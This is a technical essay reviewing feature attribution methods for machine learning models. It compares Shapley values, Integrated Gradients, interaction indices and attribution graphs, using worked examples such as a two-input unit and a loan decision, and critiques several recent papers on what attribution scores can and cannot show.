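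Such a result would not come up in ordinary cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and negative shares make no sense. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) examines how the functions in machine learning differ from those in the economic literature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore require that no attribution be negative if raising the inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output. The remaining methods average over paths along which no input moves away from its actual value. They include Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

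The second claim failed because a method could use a straight path when two inputs start and end at the same values, and a bent path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by requiring that attributions stay the same when an input's units or zero point change. The path must then have the same shape for every input and reference, and only the straight line treats identical inputs alike.

This comparison still covers only single paths. The Shapley value, which averages over many paths, meets the same requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring one path. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, too many to add in every possible order. Mixing features of the input and the reference may also produce images unlike anything in the training data. These are good reasons to choose a method, but they are unrelated to how much each input contributed.

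Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems does not assume a path. Its main condition, *symmetric monotonicity*, compares an input to one function with an input to the same function or another. If the slope for the first input is nowhere greater than the slope for the second, the first should not get more credit per unit of change than the second.

In the two-input unit, the slope for a is twice the slope for b wherever the unit is on, and both slopes are 0 wherever it is off, so symmetric monotonicity and linearity together require a to get twice as much credit as b. By completeness, the split must be (2/3, 1/3).

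This is the most direct argument for letting the weight of 2 on a determine its credit, and it is valid. But the condition assumes that credit should follow the slopes. Someone who wants to know what happens when an input disappears has no reason to accept it, because removing a and removing b have the same effect. The Shapley value's symmetry condition depends only on values at the corners, and it leads just as validly to 1/2 each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt there is a single best attribution method, and suggest that their conditions indicate the contexts where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

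### Choosing axes inside a network

Research on the inside of networks provides another argument for the straight line. A hidden layer's activations form a list of numbers, but we can often describe the computation just as well using other axes, so a good attribution method should give consistent results whichever axes we use.

Suppose a and b are two such activations, and we describe them by u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2. The two-input unit becomes max(0, 3u + v − 2). Going from the reference (a, b) = (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) raises u from 0 to 1. Since v is 0 at both points, it should presumably get no credit.

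Along the straight line, v stays at 0, so u gets the whole output. The path that raises a first takes v up to 1/2 and then back to 0, and adding up the slopes along it gives 1.5 to u and −0.5 to v. The straight line is the only path that always gives no credit to a quantity that starts and ends at the same value, whatever the axes or function.

This is a good reason to use the straight line when the axes are arbitrary. It is a weaker reason for a form, where people ask about age and income and nobody needs a score for half their difference. It also gives little support to the idea that a really contributed two thirds, because in terms of u and v, a single quantity gets all the credit. We can always get this result for a given input by choosing axes so that one points from the reference to the input.

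### Whether the shares have to add up

Some researchers would rather give up completeness. They think it is unnecessary and that no sensible rule for dividing credit can provide it. They also see no reason to care about the slope near the reference, which may be far from the input the network received. Defenders of Integrated Gradients reply that numbers are hardly attributions unless they are bounded in some way.

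The reply shows that some scale is useful, but not that the scores must add up to the output. The two-input unit's removal scores are each 1 and add up to 2, but neither exceeds the unit's output.

Dividing both removal scores by their total makes them add up to 1 only if the total isn't 0. If either input alone is enough, both scores are 0, and no rescaling changes that.

Completeness matters more when people use the scores as amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums. If an insurer wants to split a $500 premium into separate charges, the charges have to add up to $500. But how to divide the part that depends on several inputs together is a billing decision, as it was in cost sharing. Someone who only wants to know which field to correct can use the effect of correcting each one, regardless of what the effects add up to.

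### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers can also get additive contributions by holding part of a network fixed. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses this approach to describe how a language model processes a particular prompt. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a component trained to approximate their output using units that are easier to interpret. The resulting *attribution graph* shows how these units influence one another and the answer.

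To make the influences add up, the method keeps the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text takes from earlier positions, as they were for that prompt. It also fixes the factors that rescale the model's activations. A unit's input, before its threshold is applied, is then the sum of the contributions from other units plus a constant. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses the same kind of linearity to find circuits with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

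If the two-input unit were part of such a graph, a would contribute 2 to its sum and b would contribute 1. The constant is −2, so the sum is 1. These contributions are facts about the sum, and involve no choice of order or path. But they do not show whether the unit needed both inputs, as a comparison with a unit without the −2 makes clear:

| Unit | From a | From b | Constant | Sum | Output without a | Output without b |
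|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, 2a + b − 2) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, 2a + b) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The connections from a and b have the same strengths in both rows, but only the first unit needs both inputs. An analyst can tell this by comparing each contribution with the sum. Removing a contribution that is at least as large as the sum turns the unit off, provided the other contributions stay the same. Both contributions are that large in the first row, and neither is in the second.

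Holding part of the network fixed can also hide a joint effect completely. In the network that computes m × (3c + d), fixing m at 1 splits credit for the entire output of 4 between c and d and gives m no credit, although the whole output depends on m.

Attention has a similar structure, because it multiplies the information at a position by a weight. If one word makes the model attend to a second word, both words may be necessary for the answer. When the attention pattern is fixed, the graph credits the information from the second word but not the first word's effect on the weight. To test whether the first word was necessary, an analyst has to change it and rerun the original model without fixing the attention pattern.

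## Reporting the joint effect undivided

An analyst who doesn't want to divide a joint effect can give it a line of its own. For the two-input unit at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the result is:

| Inputs | Effect |
|---|---|
| a alone | 0 |
| b alone | 0 |
| a and b together | 1 |

These numbers are the Harsanyi dividends. They still depend on the reference, but they require no choice between 1/2 and 2/3.

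Sarpong and Commey name language, drug combinations and protein interactions as areas where joint effects are central. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe using joint effects to check a network that judges the tone of a text. In the phrase "not good", the two words should have a joint effect, and if the analyst finds none, the network needs fixing.

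Because the list is long, researchers usually score only small sets of inputs, and must decide what to do with joint effects that involve larger ones. Shapley's axioms don't settle this, because they allow only one rule for scoring single inputs but many rules once pairs get scores too, as *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains. Each of the following indices adds or changes a condition so that only one rule remains.

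### Four ways to score a set

The *Shapley interaction index* treats a set of inputs as one player. The set's score is its joint effect given the inputs added before it, averaged over all orders of adding the players. Single inputs get their ordinary Shapley values. For the two-input unit, the pair gets 1 and each input gets 1/2. These scores total 2 because the index counts the joint effect once for the pair and again for its members.

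Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the *Shapley–Taylor index*, which scores sets of up to k inputs. Each set of fewer than k inputs gets its Harsanyi dividend. Each set of exactly k inputs gets its dividend plus a share of every larger joint effect that includes it. For the two-input unit, k = 2 gives the three numbers in the table above.

*Faith-Shap* chooses scores for sets of inputs so that, for any group of inputs, the scores of all the sets inside it add up as closely as possible to the model's output for that group. When pairs can be scored, three scores can match the two-input unit exactly, so Faith-Shap also gives 0 to each input and 1 to the pair.

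*Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) adds inputs in groups as well as one at a time, and credits each group with the change it brings. For the two-input unit, the first addition is equally likely to be a, b or both. If a is added first, b completes the output and gets the credit, and vice versa. If both are added together, the pair gets the credit. So a, b and the pair each get 1/3.

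All four indices keep additivity and a version of symmetry, but differ in other respects:

| Index | Do the scores add up to the change in output? | Does a pair with an unused input always get 0? | Distinctive condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Yes | A pair's score is one input's score with the other always present, minus its score with the other always absent |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Yes | Sets below the maximum size get no part of larger joint effects |
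| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | The scores approximate the model as closely as possible |
| Joint Shapley | Yes | No | A set gets 0 if adding the whole set never changes the output |

Unlike the other three, the joint Shapley value measures how much adding a set of inputs changes the output, so it can credit a pair that has no joint effect. Suppose a model outputs a and ignores c, and both are 1. The value gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to the pair {a, c}, even though c contributes nothing to the output.

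The difference also appears with two switches that control the same light. Flipping either switch alone turns the light on, and flipping both leaves it off. The pair has a joint effect of −2, because each switch alone adds 1 but flipping both adds 0. Its joint Shapley value is 0, because flipping both switches makes no difference. The joint Shapley value suits someone who wants to know what adding a whole set does, but it does not isolate the part of an output that needed the whole set.

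### The same problem with three inputs

Now suppose an output of 1 needs a, b and c. If the analyst scores only single inputs and pairs, the indices give:

| Index | Each input | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Joint Shapley | 5/18 | 1/18 | 1 |

(A table in Harris and colleagues' paper implies 1/3 for each pair under the Shapley interaction index, but the formula they print gives 1/2.)

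No pair produces anything without the third input, yet every index gives the pairs some credit. The Shapley–Taylor calculation shows why. It averages each pair's joint effect over all orders of the inputs, counting as present only the inputs that come before both members of the pair. The pair {a, b} has a joint effect of 1 if c is already present and 0 otherwise. Since c comes first in a third of the orders, the pair gets 1/3. The other two pairs also get 1/3 each, so the index splits the three-way effect equally among the pairs.

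The original problem recurs here with pairs instead of single inputs. The function does not distinguish between the pairs, and the scores have to add up, so each pair gets the same amount. But no third of the output came from a and b alone. In general, when a joint effect has more members than the maximum set size k, Shapley–Taylor divides it equally among all its subsets of k members. With a limit of two, the four words of the idiom "raining cats and dogs" form six pairs that get 1/6 each, including "cats" with "and".

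Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that scores for the largest allowed sets also reflect bigger joint effects, and that raising the limit makes the explanation longer. Tsai and colleagues object that this gives too much to the largest sets. Their own index spreads the approximation error differently, as we can see by adding up the scores for each number of inputs:

| Inputs present | Actual output | Sum of Shapley–Taylor scores | Sum of Faith-Shap scores |
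|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap has the smaller total squared error, 1/6 compared with 1/3. It achieves this by giving each input a negative score, although adding an input never lowers the output. A reader could easily mistake that score for evidence that the input reduced the output.

If the analyst allows sets of three, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else. The Shapley interaction index also gives the triple 1, but it gives credit to the smaller sets too, so its scores total 7/2. Joint Shapley values give the triple only 1/7, each pair 1/21 and each input 5/21. To avoid dividing the output, scores that sum to it must include sets as large as the largest joint effect, and the index must give smaller sets no credit for that effect.

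If the list has to be short, the analyst can instead report the dividends of single inputs and pairs, which are all 0 here, and add the line "1 unit needs three or more inputs" for the unassigned remainder. This is less informative than naming the triple, but it doesn't credit any pair with an effect that requires all three inputs. A remainder of 0 doesn't prove that there are no joint effects of three or more inputs, because such effects can cancel.

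### Joint effects that leak into single scores

Gradient methods can also score pairs of inputs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) does this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives each input an attribution, which is itself a function of all the inputs, so a second application can divide it among them. This gives a score for every pair, including each input paired with itself. A third application gives scores for triples.

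It is tempting to read an input's score with itself as its separate effect. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that this is wrong. They use the function x₁ + x₁x₂² with a reference of zeros. Only the first term is a separate effect, because the second disappears if either input is 0. The methods they compare divide the second term as follows:

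| Method | Share given to x₁ alone | Share given to x₂ alone | Share given to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value applied twice | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients applied twice | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta-attribution, with either underlying method | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leak is just as serious in the two-input unit. Applying Integrated Gradients twice gives about 0.49 to a alone, 0.15 to b alone and 0.36 to the pair, although neither input produces any output alone. Software that calculates the pair's score from second derivatives would give the pair 0, because those derivatives are 0 wherever they exist in this unit.

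Higher-order versions of Integrated Gradients still assign part of a joint effect to single inputs and smaller groups. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with a reference of zeros, each application of Integrated Gradients divides the product into three equal parts. Three applications produce 27 equal parts, and only six of them involve all three inputs. The triple therefore gets 2/9 of an effect that needed all three. The share is 1/2 for a product of two inputs and 3/32 for a product of four.

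This affects how to read Butler and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model on 500 samples generated, with some noise, from this formula:

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

The second- and third-order scores identified the sets of inputs that appear together in the formula. This is good evidence that the method can find joint effects, but the size of a score doesn't measure how much of the output comes from joint effects.

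They also examined three houses in a model of Taipei property prices, where distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly. The model passes its score through a logistic function, so some of the pattern may come from the output scale rather than from how the model combines these inputs.

Baniecki and colleagues avoid the leak by holding an input at its actual value while studying its attribution. A *meta-attribution* measures how much a second input changes the attribution of the first. For the two-input unit, Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to a when b is absent and 2/3 when b is present, so the meta-attribution from b to a is 2/3. The meta-attribution from a to b is 1/3. Neither input has an effect by itself, and the two meta-attributions add up to the whole joint effect.

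With the Shapley value as the underlying method, the two directions each equal 1/2. So meta-attributions correctly assign the whole effect to the pair, but the directions reproduce the earlier disagreement about how to split it. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, with the Shapley value, the two directions always add to the pair's Shapley–Taylor score. A three-way effect is therefore still split among three pairs.

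Their tests show why scores for pairs can be useful. In one, they put four pictures in a grid and asked which parts of the grid a vision-language model matched with each word. They measured how much of the explanation fell on correct pairs of words and pictures; random guessing would score 0.25. When the text named four objects, an existing gradient method scored 0.25 on CLIP, because its single map for the whole text cannot show which word goes with which picture. The meta-attribution version scored 0.84. An earlier method for scoring pairs, exCLIP, scored slightly higher at 0.86 but took much longer. They describe their analysis of language models as a qualitative look at a few prompts, so the evidence there is weaker.

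### A method with the opposite sign

*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) proposes localized CBFI (case-based feature importance), another way to separate individual and joint effects. An input's "main effect" is the fall in output after replacing that input with random values from the data. The "interaction" between two inputs is the fall after replacing both, minus their two main effects. Oh calls a positive interaction synergy and a negative one suppression.

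With zeros as replacements, these definitions give the following results at (1, 1):

| Function | Main effect of a | Main effect of b | Interaction | Oh's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | Suppression |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy |

Most readers would expect the opposite. The formula is the usual joint effect with its sign changed, because it measures removals from the actual input instead of additions to the reference. Both descriptions reproduce all four outputs of an AND function, but an analyst who trusted the labels would conclude that the spark and the oxygen suppress each other.

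Oh reports a test with the formula x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ plus noise, in which the average interaction score for the features in the product was 1,953 times the average for the other two. The ratio was 42 for SHAP interaction values and 14 for an older statistic. The first ratio is so large mainly because its denominator is very small, 0.0006, so it does not mean that the method measures joint effects 1,953 times as well.

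Oh also reports main effects near 0 for a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, which is hard to reconcile with the equations. If each input is on half the time, replacing either one at random lowers an output of 1 to an average of 1/2. The main effects are then 1/2 each, and the interaction is −1/2. Main effects near 0 could come from averaging over cases in which positive and negative values cancel, but they don't describe any single prediction.

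In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that smoking had almost no main effect and acted mostly through interactions with age and body-mass index. In Oh's other 2026 paper, smoking had a large effect on its own in a model of such costs. Whether an effect counts as separate evidently depends on the definition. The method also covers only pairs of inputs, and Oh tested it only on tabular data.

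### How many joint effects there are to report

The number of sets grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Pairs | Triples | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A photograph or a long prompt has far more than 100 inputs. To save time, Dhamdhere and colleagues first select inputs with high individual attributions and then calculate joint effects only among those. This shortcut can miss inputs whose separate and joint effects cancel. Each of the two light switches has a Shapley value of 0, so the shortcut would drop both, although either one can turn on the light.

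*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) uses a pairwise approximation for language models, because calculating every combination would take too much computation. It then reduces each pair's interactions, one for each possible output word, to a single magnitude. This loses the sign, so a pair that works like AND can get the same score as one that works like OR.

The results can also be hard to read. The dividends for a two-out-of-three vote were 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. These numbers are correct, but "any two of the three votes were enough" is much clearer. Baniecki and colleagues concede that scoring larger sets makes explanations harder to read and slower to compute.

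Such lists would be more practical if most joint effects in real networks were negligible. Dhamdhere and colleagues expected deep networks to have "an abundance" of strong joint effects, since such networks build complex features out of simple inputs. Ren, Li and colleagues argue in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that a few are enough to represent how a network reaches its output. Both views can be right, because a thousand strong effects would be a lot to read but only 0.1% of the possible subsets of 20 inputs.

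Ren and colleagues prove that the full list of dividends reproduces the network's output for every combination of present and missing inputs. The same holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, so the proof is not evidence that networks are simple. Their evidence that a short list is enough comes from experiments, and there are three reasons to be cautious about such results.

First, the number of effects depends on which kinds the analyst allows. If any one of ten inputs is enough for an output, each of the 1,023 dividends is 1 or −1, but a single OR effect describes the same function. Zheng and colleagues, from the same research group, allow both AND and OR effects. This can shorten the list considerably, but the description is no longer unique. The analyst can describe an OR of two inputs with one OR effect, or with an effect of 1 for each input and a joint effect of −1. If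 the analyst picks the shortest description, some of its simplicity comes from that choice.

Second, small effects can add up. With 20 inputs, a million omitted effects of 0.001 each would total 1,000 if they all had the same sign. A convincing test should therefore check both how many effects are small and how well the short list predicts outputs for new combinations of inputs.

Third, the joint effect also depends on the reference. Five times six was entirely a joint effect relative to zeros, but only partly relative to ones. Similarly, a network that looks simple relative to a black image may look more complicated relative to a blurred one.

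### When to treat several inputs as one

Grouping inputs before calculating their scores can make the list much shorter. In the larger network from earlier, max(0, 2a + b − 2) + 3c + d, suppose the analyst treats a and b as a single feature that is either present or absent. With all inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, that feature contributes 1 to the output of 5, c contributes 3 and d contributes 1, with no joint effects between them. Removing a group, keeping only that group and calculating its Shapley value all give the same numbers, and adding the Integrated Gradients scores of a and b also gives 1. The disagreement over how to split the credit between a and b doesn't affect these results, because the two inputs share one score.

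A group is therefore a good unit for explaining an output when no joint effect combines any of its members with anything outside it. An analyst can test this condition because it depends on the function and the reference, and it may hold for one input but not another. The explanation should add that both a and b were necessary, because a group whose members combine like OR would get the same score.

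Sometimes the only group that passes this test is too large to be useful. In the network that computes m × (3c + d), m has a joint effect of 3 with c and of 1 with d. Combining all three inputs would give a single effect of 4 and lose the difference between c and d, so listing the two overlapping pairs, m with c and m with d, is better here.

An analyst can also group inputs by meaning, for example by combining two fields that record the same fact. This is reasonable even if the fields have joint effects with other inputs. But an applicant who can correct the two fields separately still needs to know what each correction would do.

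## Checking what an attribution allows one to conclude

People usually want an attribution as evidence for a further conclusion, such as what a rejected applicant should change. Even a correctly calculated score may not support that conclusion.

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant's income and credit history both pass, and an applicant fails both. Compared with someone who passes both, the output falls from 1 to 0, and each failure has a Shapley value of −1/2, half of that drop. Fixing only one of them would still leave the loan denied, so the applicant can't conclude from the attribution that a higher income alone would bring approval closer.

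Lenders with different rules could give this applicant the same scores:

| Lender's rule | Score for each failure | Output after repairing one | Output after repairing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends if both pass | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lends if at least one passes | −1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lends half the amount for each pass | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under the first rule the rejection is overdetermined, because either failure alone would have caused it. An applicant whom the same lender approved gets +1/2 for each pass when compared with someone who fails both, and would be rejected without either one. So even with one lender and one method, an input can score 1/2 whether or not changing it alone would change the outcome.

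### The same score with opposite behaviour

The loan example depends on a joint effect, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result that applies even when no inputs interact. It concerns what one can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near the actual input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

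Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The Shapley value, as SHAP uses it, and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, some reference cases must lie outside the small neighbourhood the question is about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption for most questions of interest.

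A model f with a single feature illustrates the construction. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0. Every method that satisfies completeness then assigns the feature an attribution of f(1) − f(0).

| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

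Three of the functions have an attribution of 1, but a slight increase in x raises the output of one, leaves another unchanged and lowers the third. The last function behaves exactly like x near the input but has an attribution of 0. We can produce any such combination by changing the function at the reference while keeping it the same near the input. If the reference is a population, we change the outputs for cases far from the input until the population's average output has the value we need.

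The main theorem concerns any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". Both x and min(3x, 2 − x) receive a score of 1, so the rule must treat them alike. If it outputs "rises" with probability p, it is correct for x with probability p and for the other function with probability 1 − p. Its two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

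This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions mislead half the time for the networks people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the input at 1 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope differ in sign for 25% to 50% of these functions. This is correct if the reference values average zero, but their stated condition is weaker. It allows a reference fixed at 0.8, and with n = 2 the signs then differ for only about 2% of the functions.

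Later papers sometimes misstate the main theorem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that no method can be both complete and linear, but the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are both. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that methods must disagree. In the table above, however, every complete method gives the same score, and that score does not settle the question.

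The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which is not complete. At x = 1 the four functions have slopes of 1, 0, −1 and 1, which correctly predict the effect of a small enough change. But slopes are little help with larger changes or with yes-or-no decisions such as the lender's.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They used five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image collections. For each, they trained ten networks and picked 20 examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the attributions could show if raising the feature increases the output and if the output is unusually sensitive to it.

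SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which depend on the model's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

The failure on the question about direction may arise partly because the experiments treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output. This interpretation can be wrong even for the function f(x) = x. With an input of −1 and a reference of 0, the attribution is −1, yet raising x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the input's difference from the reference gives the correct slope of 1. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference set every feature to its minimum, which fits this explanation because the difference is then never negative. Still, the experiments test a real practice,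 since Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work in which scores are used the same way.

They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the rejected applicant, this means running the model three times, with only the income made acceptable, only the credit history made acceptable, and then both. The third run is essential because changing one feature at a time would suggest that nothing the applicant does can help.

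The number of model runs a direct test needs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray, and test whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time.

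### Zero scores for features that matter

A reader may draw a more modest conclusion from a score, namely that a feature with a score of 0 made no difference. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, a paper from the AAAI conference, show that this can be wrong too. Their example is a small decision tree with two on/off features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
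| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The actual input is (1, 1), and the reference is the average over all four rows, 3/4. Changing x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 1, but setting x₁ to 0 raises the output to 3/2.

The Shapley values give the opposite result. Learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if we learn it first, and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if we learn it second. These changes average to 0, so x₁ gets 0. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output by 1/2 if we learn it first and doesn't change it if we learn it second, so x₂ gets the average, 1/4.

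Létoffé and colleagues say that they ignore changes of up to 0.5, but their tables count the change from 1 to 3/2, which is exactly 0.5. If they ignored that change, holding x₂ at 1 would also be enough to keep the output "unchanged", so x₂ would be relevant. The example therefore needs a threshold below 0.5, and any such threshold works.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the value function rather than the Shapley formula, and propose a replacement. Their function gives a set of features a value of 1 if holding those features at their actual values guarantees the output whatever values the others take, and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ alone guarantees the output and x₂ alone does not, so the new scores are 1 and 0. They prove that, under this rule, a feature scores 0 exactly when it belongs to no smallest set that guarantees the output.

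This makes a score of 0 much more informative, but it does not help the rejected applicant. That applicant's two failures each get 1/2 because either one alone guarantees rejection. The approved applicant's two passes also get 1/2 each, although only both together guarantee approval. The repaired scores correctly identify both features as relevant in both cases, but they do not show whether changing one feature is enough to change the decision.

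The new scores can also be hard to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to calculate. Létoffé and colleagues therefore offer sSHAP, a version that is easier to compute. It runs the existing software on a yes-or-no version of the model that records only whether the output stays the same. In their test on six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP never did. They chose trees with known problems, however, so the 43 cases do not show how common the error is. sSHAP also comes with no guarantee.

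One can defend the original score as a measure of how much knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output across the four rows. But it is a mistake to read the score as the effect of changing x₂ in this case.

### When methods agree or disagree

Comparing several methods is not a reliable way to check a score because the methods often conflict, as Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between explanations, and used the answers to design measures for comparing six methods.

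When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing their references and value functions, and finally measuring the approximation error in each. An analyst should report that the methods disagree in substance only if everything matches. For the two-input unit, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients pass all these checks and still give (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3), respectively. The difference comes from how they divide the joint effect, and further checks would not show an error in either method.

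Agreement between methods can be equally uninformative. If the lender's program multiplies the two pass marks, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both assign −1/2 to each of the rejected applicant's failures, yet repairing only one failure would still leave the applicant rejected.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between attribution methods as something developers can control while training a model. If such training reduces the joint effects in a network, the network's attribution scores will become easier to interpret. But a developer would have to measure those effects separately, because symmetry could also produce agreement, as it does for the lender.

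### When accurate models disagree

The studies above keep the model fixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP scores from different models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, then compared the models' scores in cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5.

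Tree-based models agreed more with each other (average correlation 0.68) than with the logistic regression (0.42). For defendants whom both kinds of model classed as likely to reoffend, XGBoost, a tree-based model, gave the most weight to prior convictions, while the logistic regression gave the most to age.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement. The evidence supports a difference between model types, but the size of that difference is uncertain. The study used one SHAP program for the trees and another for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the software. With LIME, on five of the data sets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In a further experiment, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, but this is weak evidence of stability because XGBoost's default settings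 involve no random sampling, so the models were probably identical. Neural networks disagreed substantially with one another in 34.4% of comparisons.

Different scores for different models aren't necessarily a fault, because two models can predict the same class for one person and still be different functions. All three lenders in the table at the start of this section would lend the applicant nothing, and so would a fourth that looked only at income. The correct scores for that fourth lender would be −1 for income and 0 for credit history.

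### Inputs that can stand in for each other

Scores can also change when someone retrains the same type of model, particularly if two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose a form has two fields, x₁ and x₂, that always match. Three models fit the data equally well:

| Model | Attributions at (1, 1), reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

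Small chance differences in training may determine which model we get. Caraker and colleagues build a general argument on this kind of case. They want a ranking of features by overall importance to a model to have three properties: it reflects the model, stays the same after retraining, and gives every feature a definite place. They call the last property "completeness", which here doesn't mean that scores add up to the output.

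If retraining can produce one model that relies more on x₁ and another that relies more on x₂, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same across both, and place one input above the other. A ranking that reflects each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same misdescribes at least one of the models unless it reports a tie, which leaves the inputs unordered.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion follows almost immediately if both models can occur. How often they do is an empirical question. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. That is sensible for someone studying which features are useful for prediction. But an applicant is judged by one particular model, and if that model uses only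 x₁, an average score of 1/2 for each feature would be wrong.

This instability is different from the problem of joint necessity. Each of the three models above is additive, so removal, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for it. The uncertainty is about which model will come out of training. With jointly necessary inputs, the methods can give different scores even if retraining produces exactly the same model every time.

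An analyst can tell the two problems apart by changing one thing at a time. If the scores change when the model is retrained but the method stays the same, interchangeable features are a likely cause. If the scores change when the division rule changes but the model, reference and value function stay the same, the cause is a joint effect. Both problems can occur together, for instance when a lender requires applicants to pass an income check and either of two matching fields can satisfy it.

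Both 2026 papers are preprints, and neither lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it. Caraker and colleagues, who describe themselves as independent researchers, verified their theorems with Lean, a proof-checking program. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions describe real models. Some of the numerical results assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it.

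### Judging a published attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report:

- the model and the output it explains
- what counts as a feature
- the reference
- the value function
- the path or the way of sampling combinations
- the axioms that the method satisfies
- the approximation error
- whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised or its training labels shuffled
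- a measure of how well the scores match the model's behaviour, and one of their stability
- known problems that may apply

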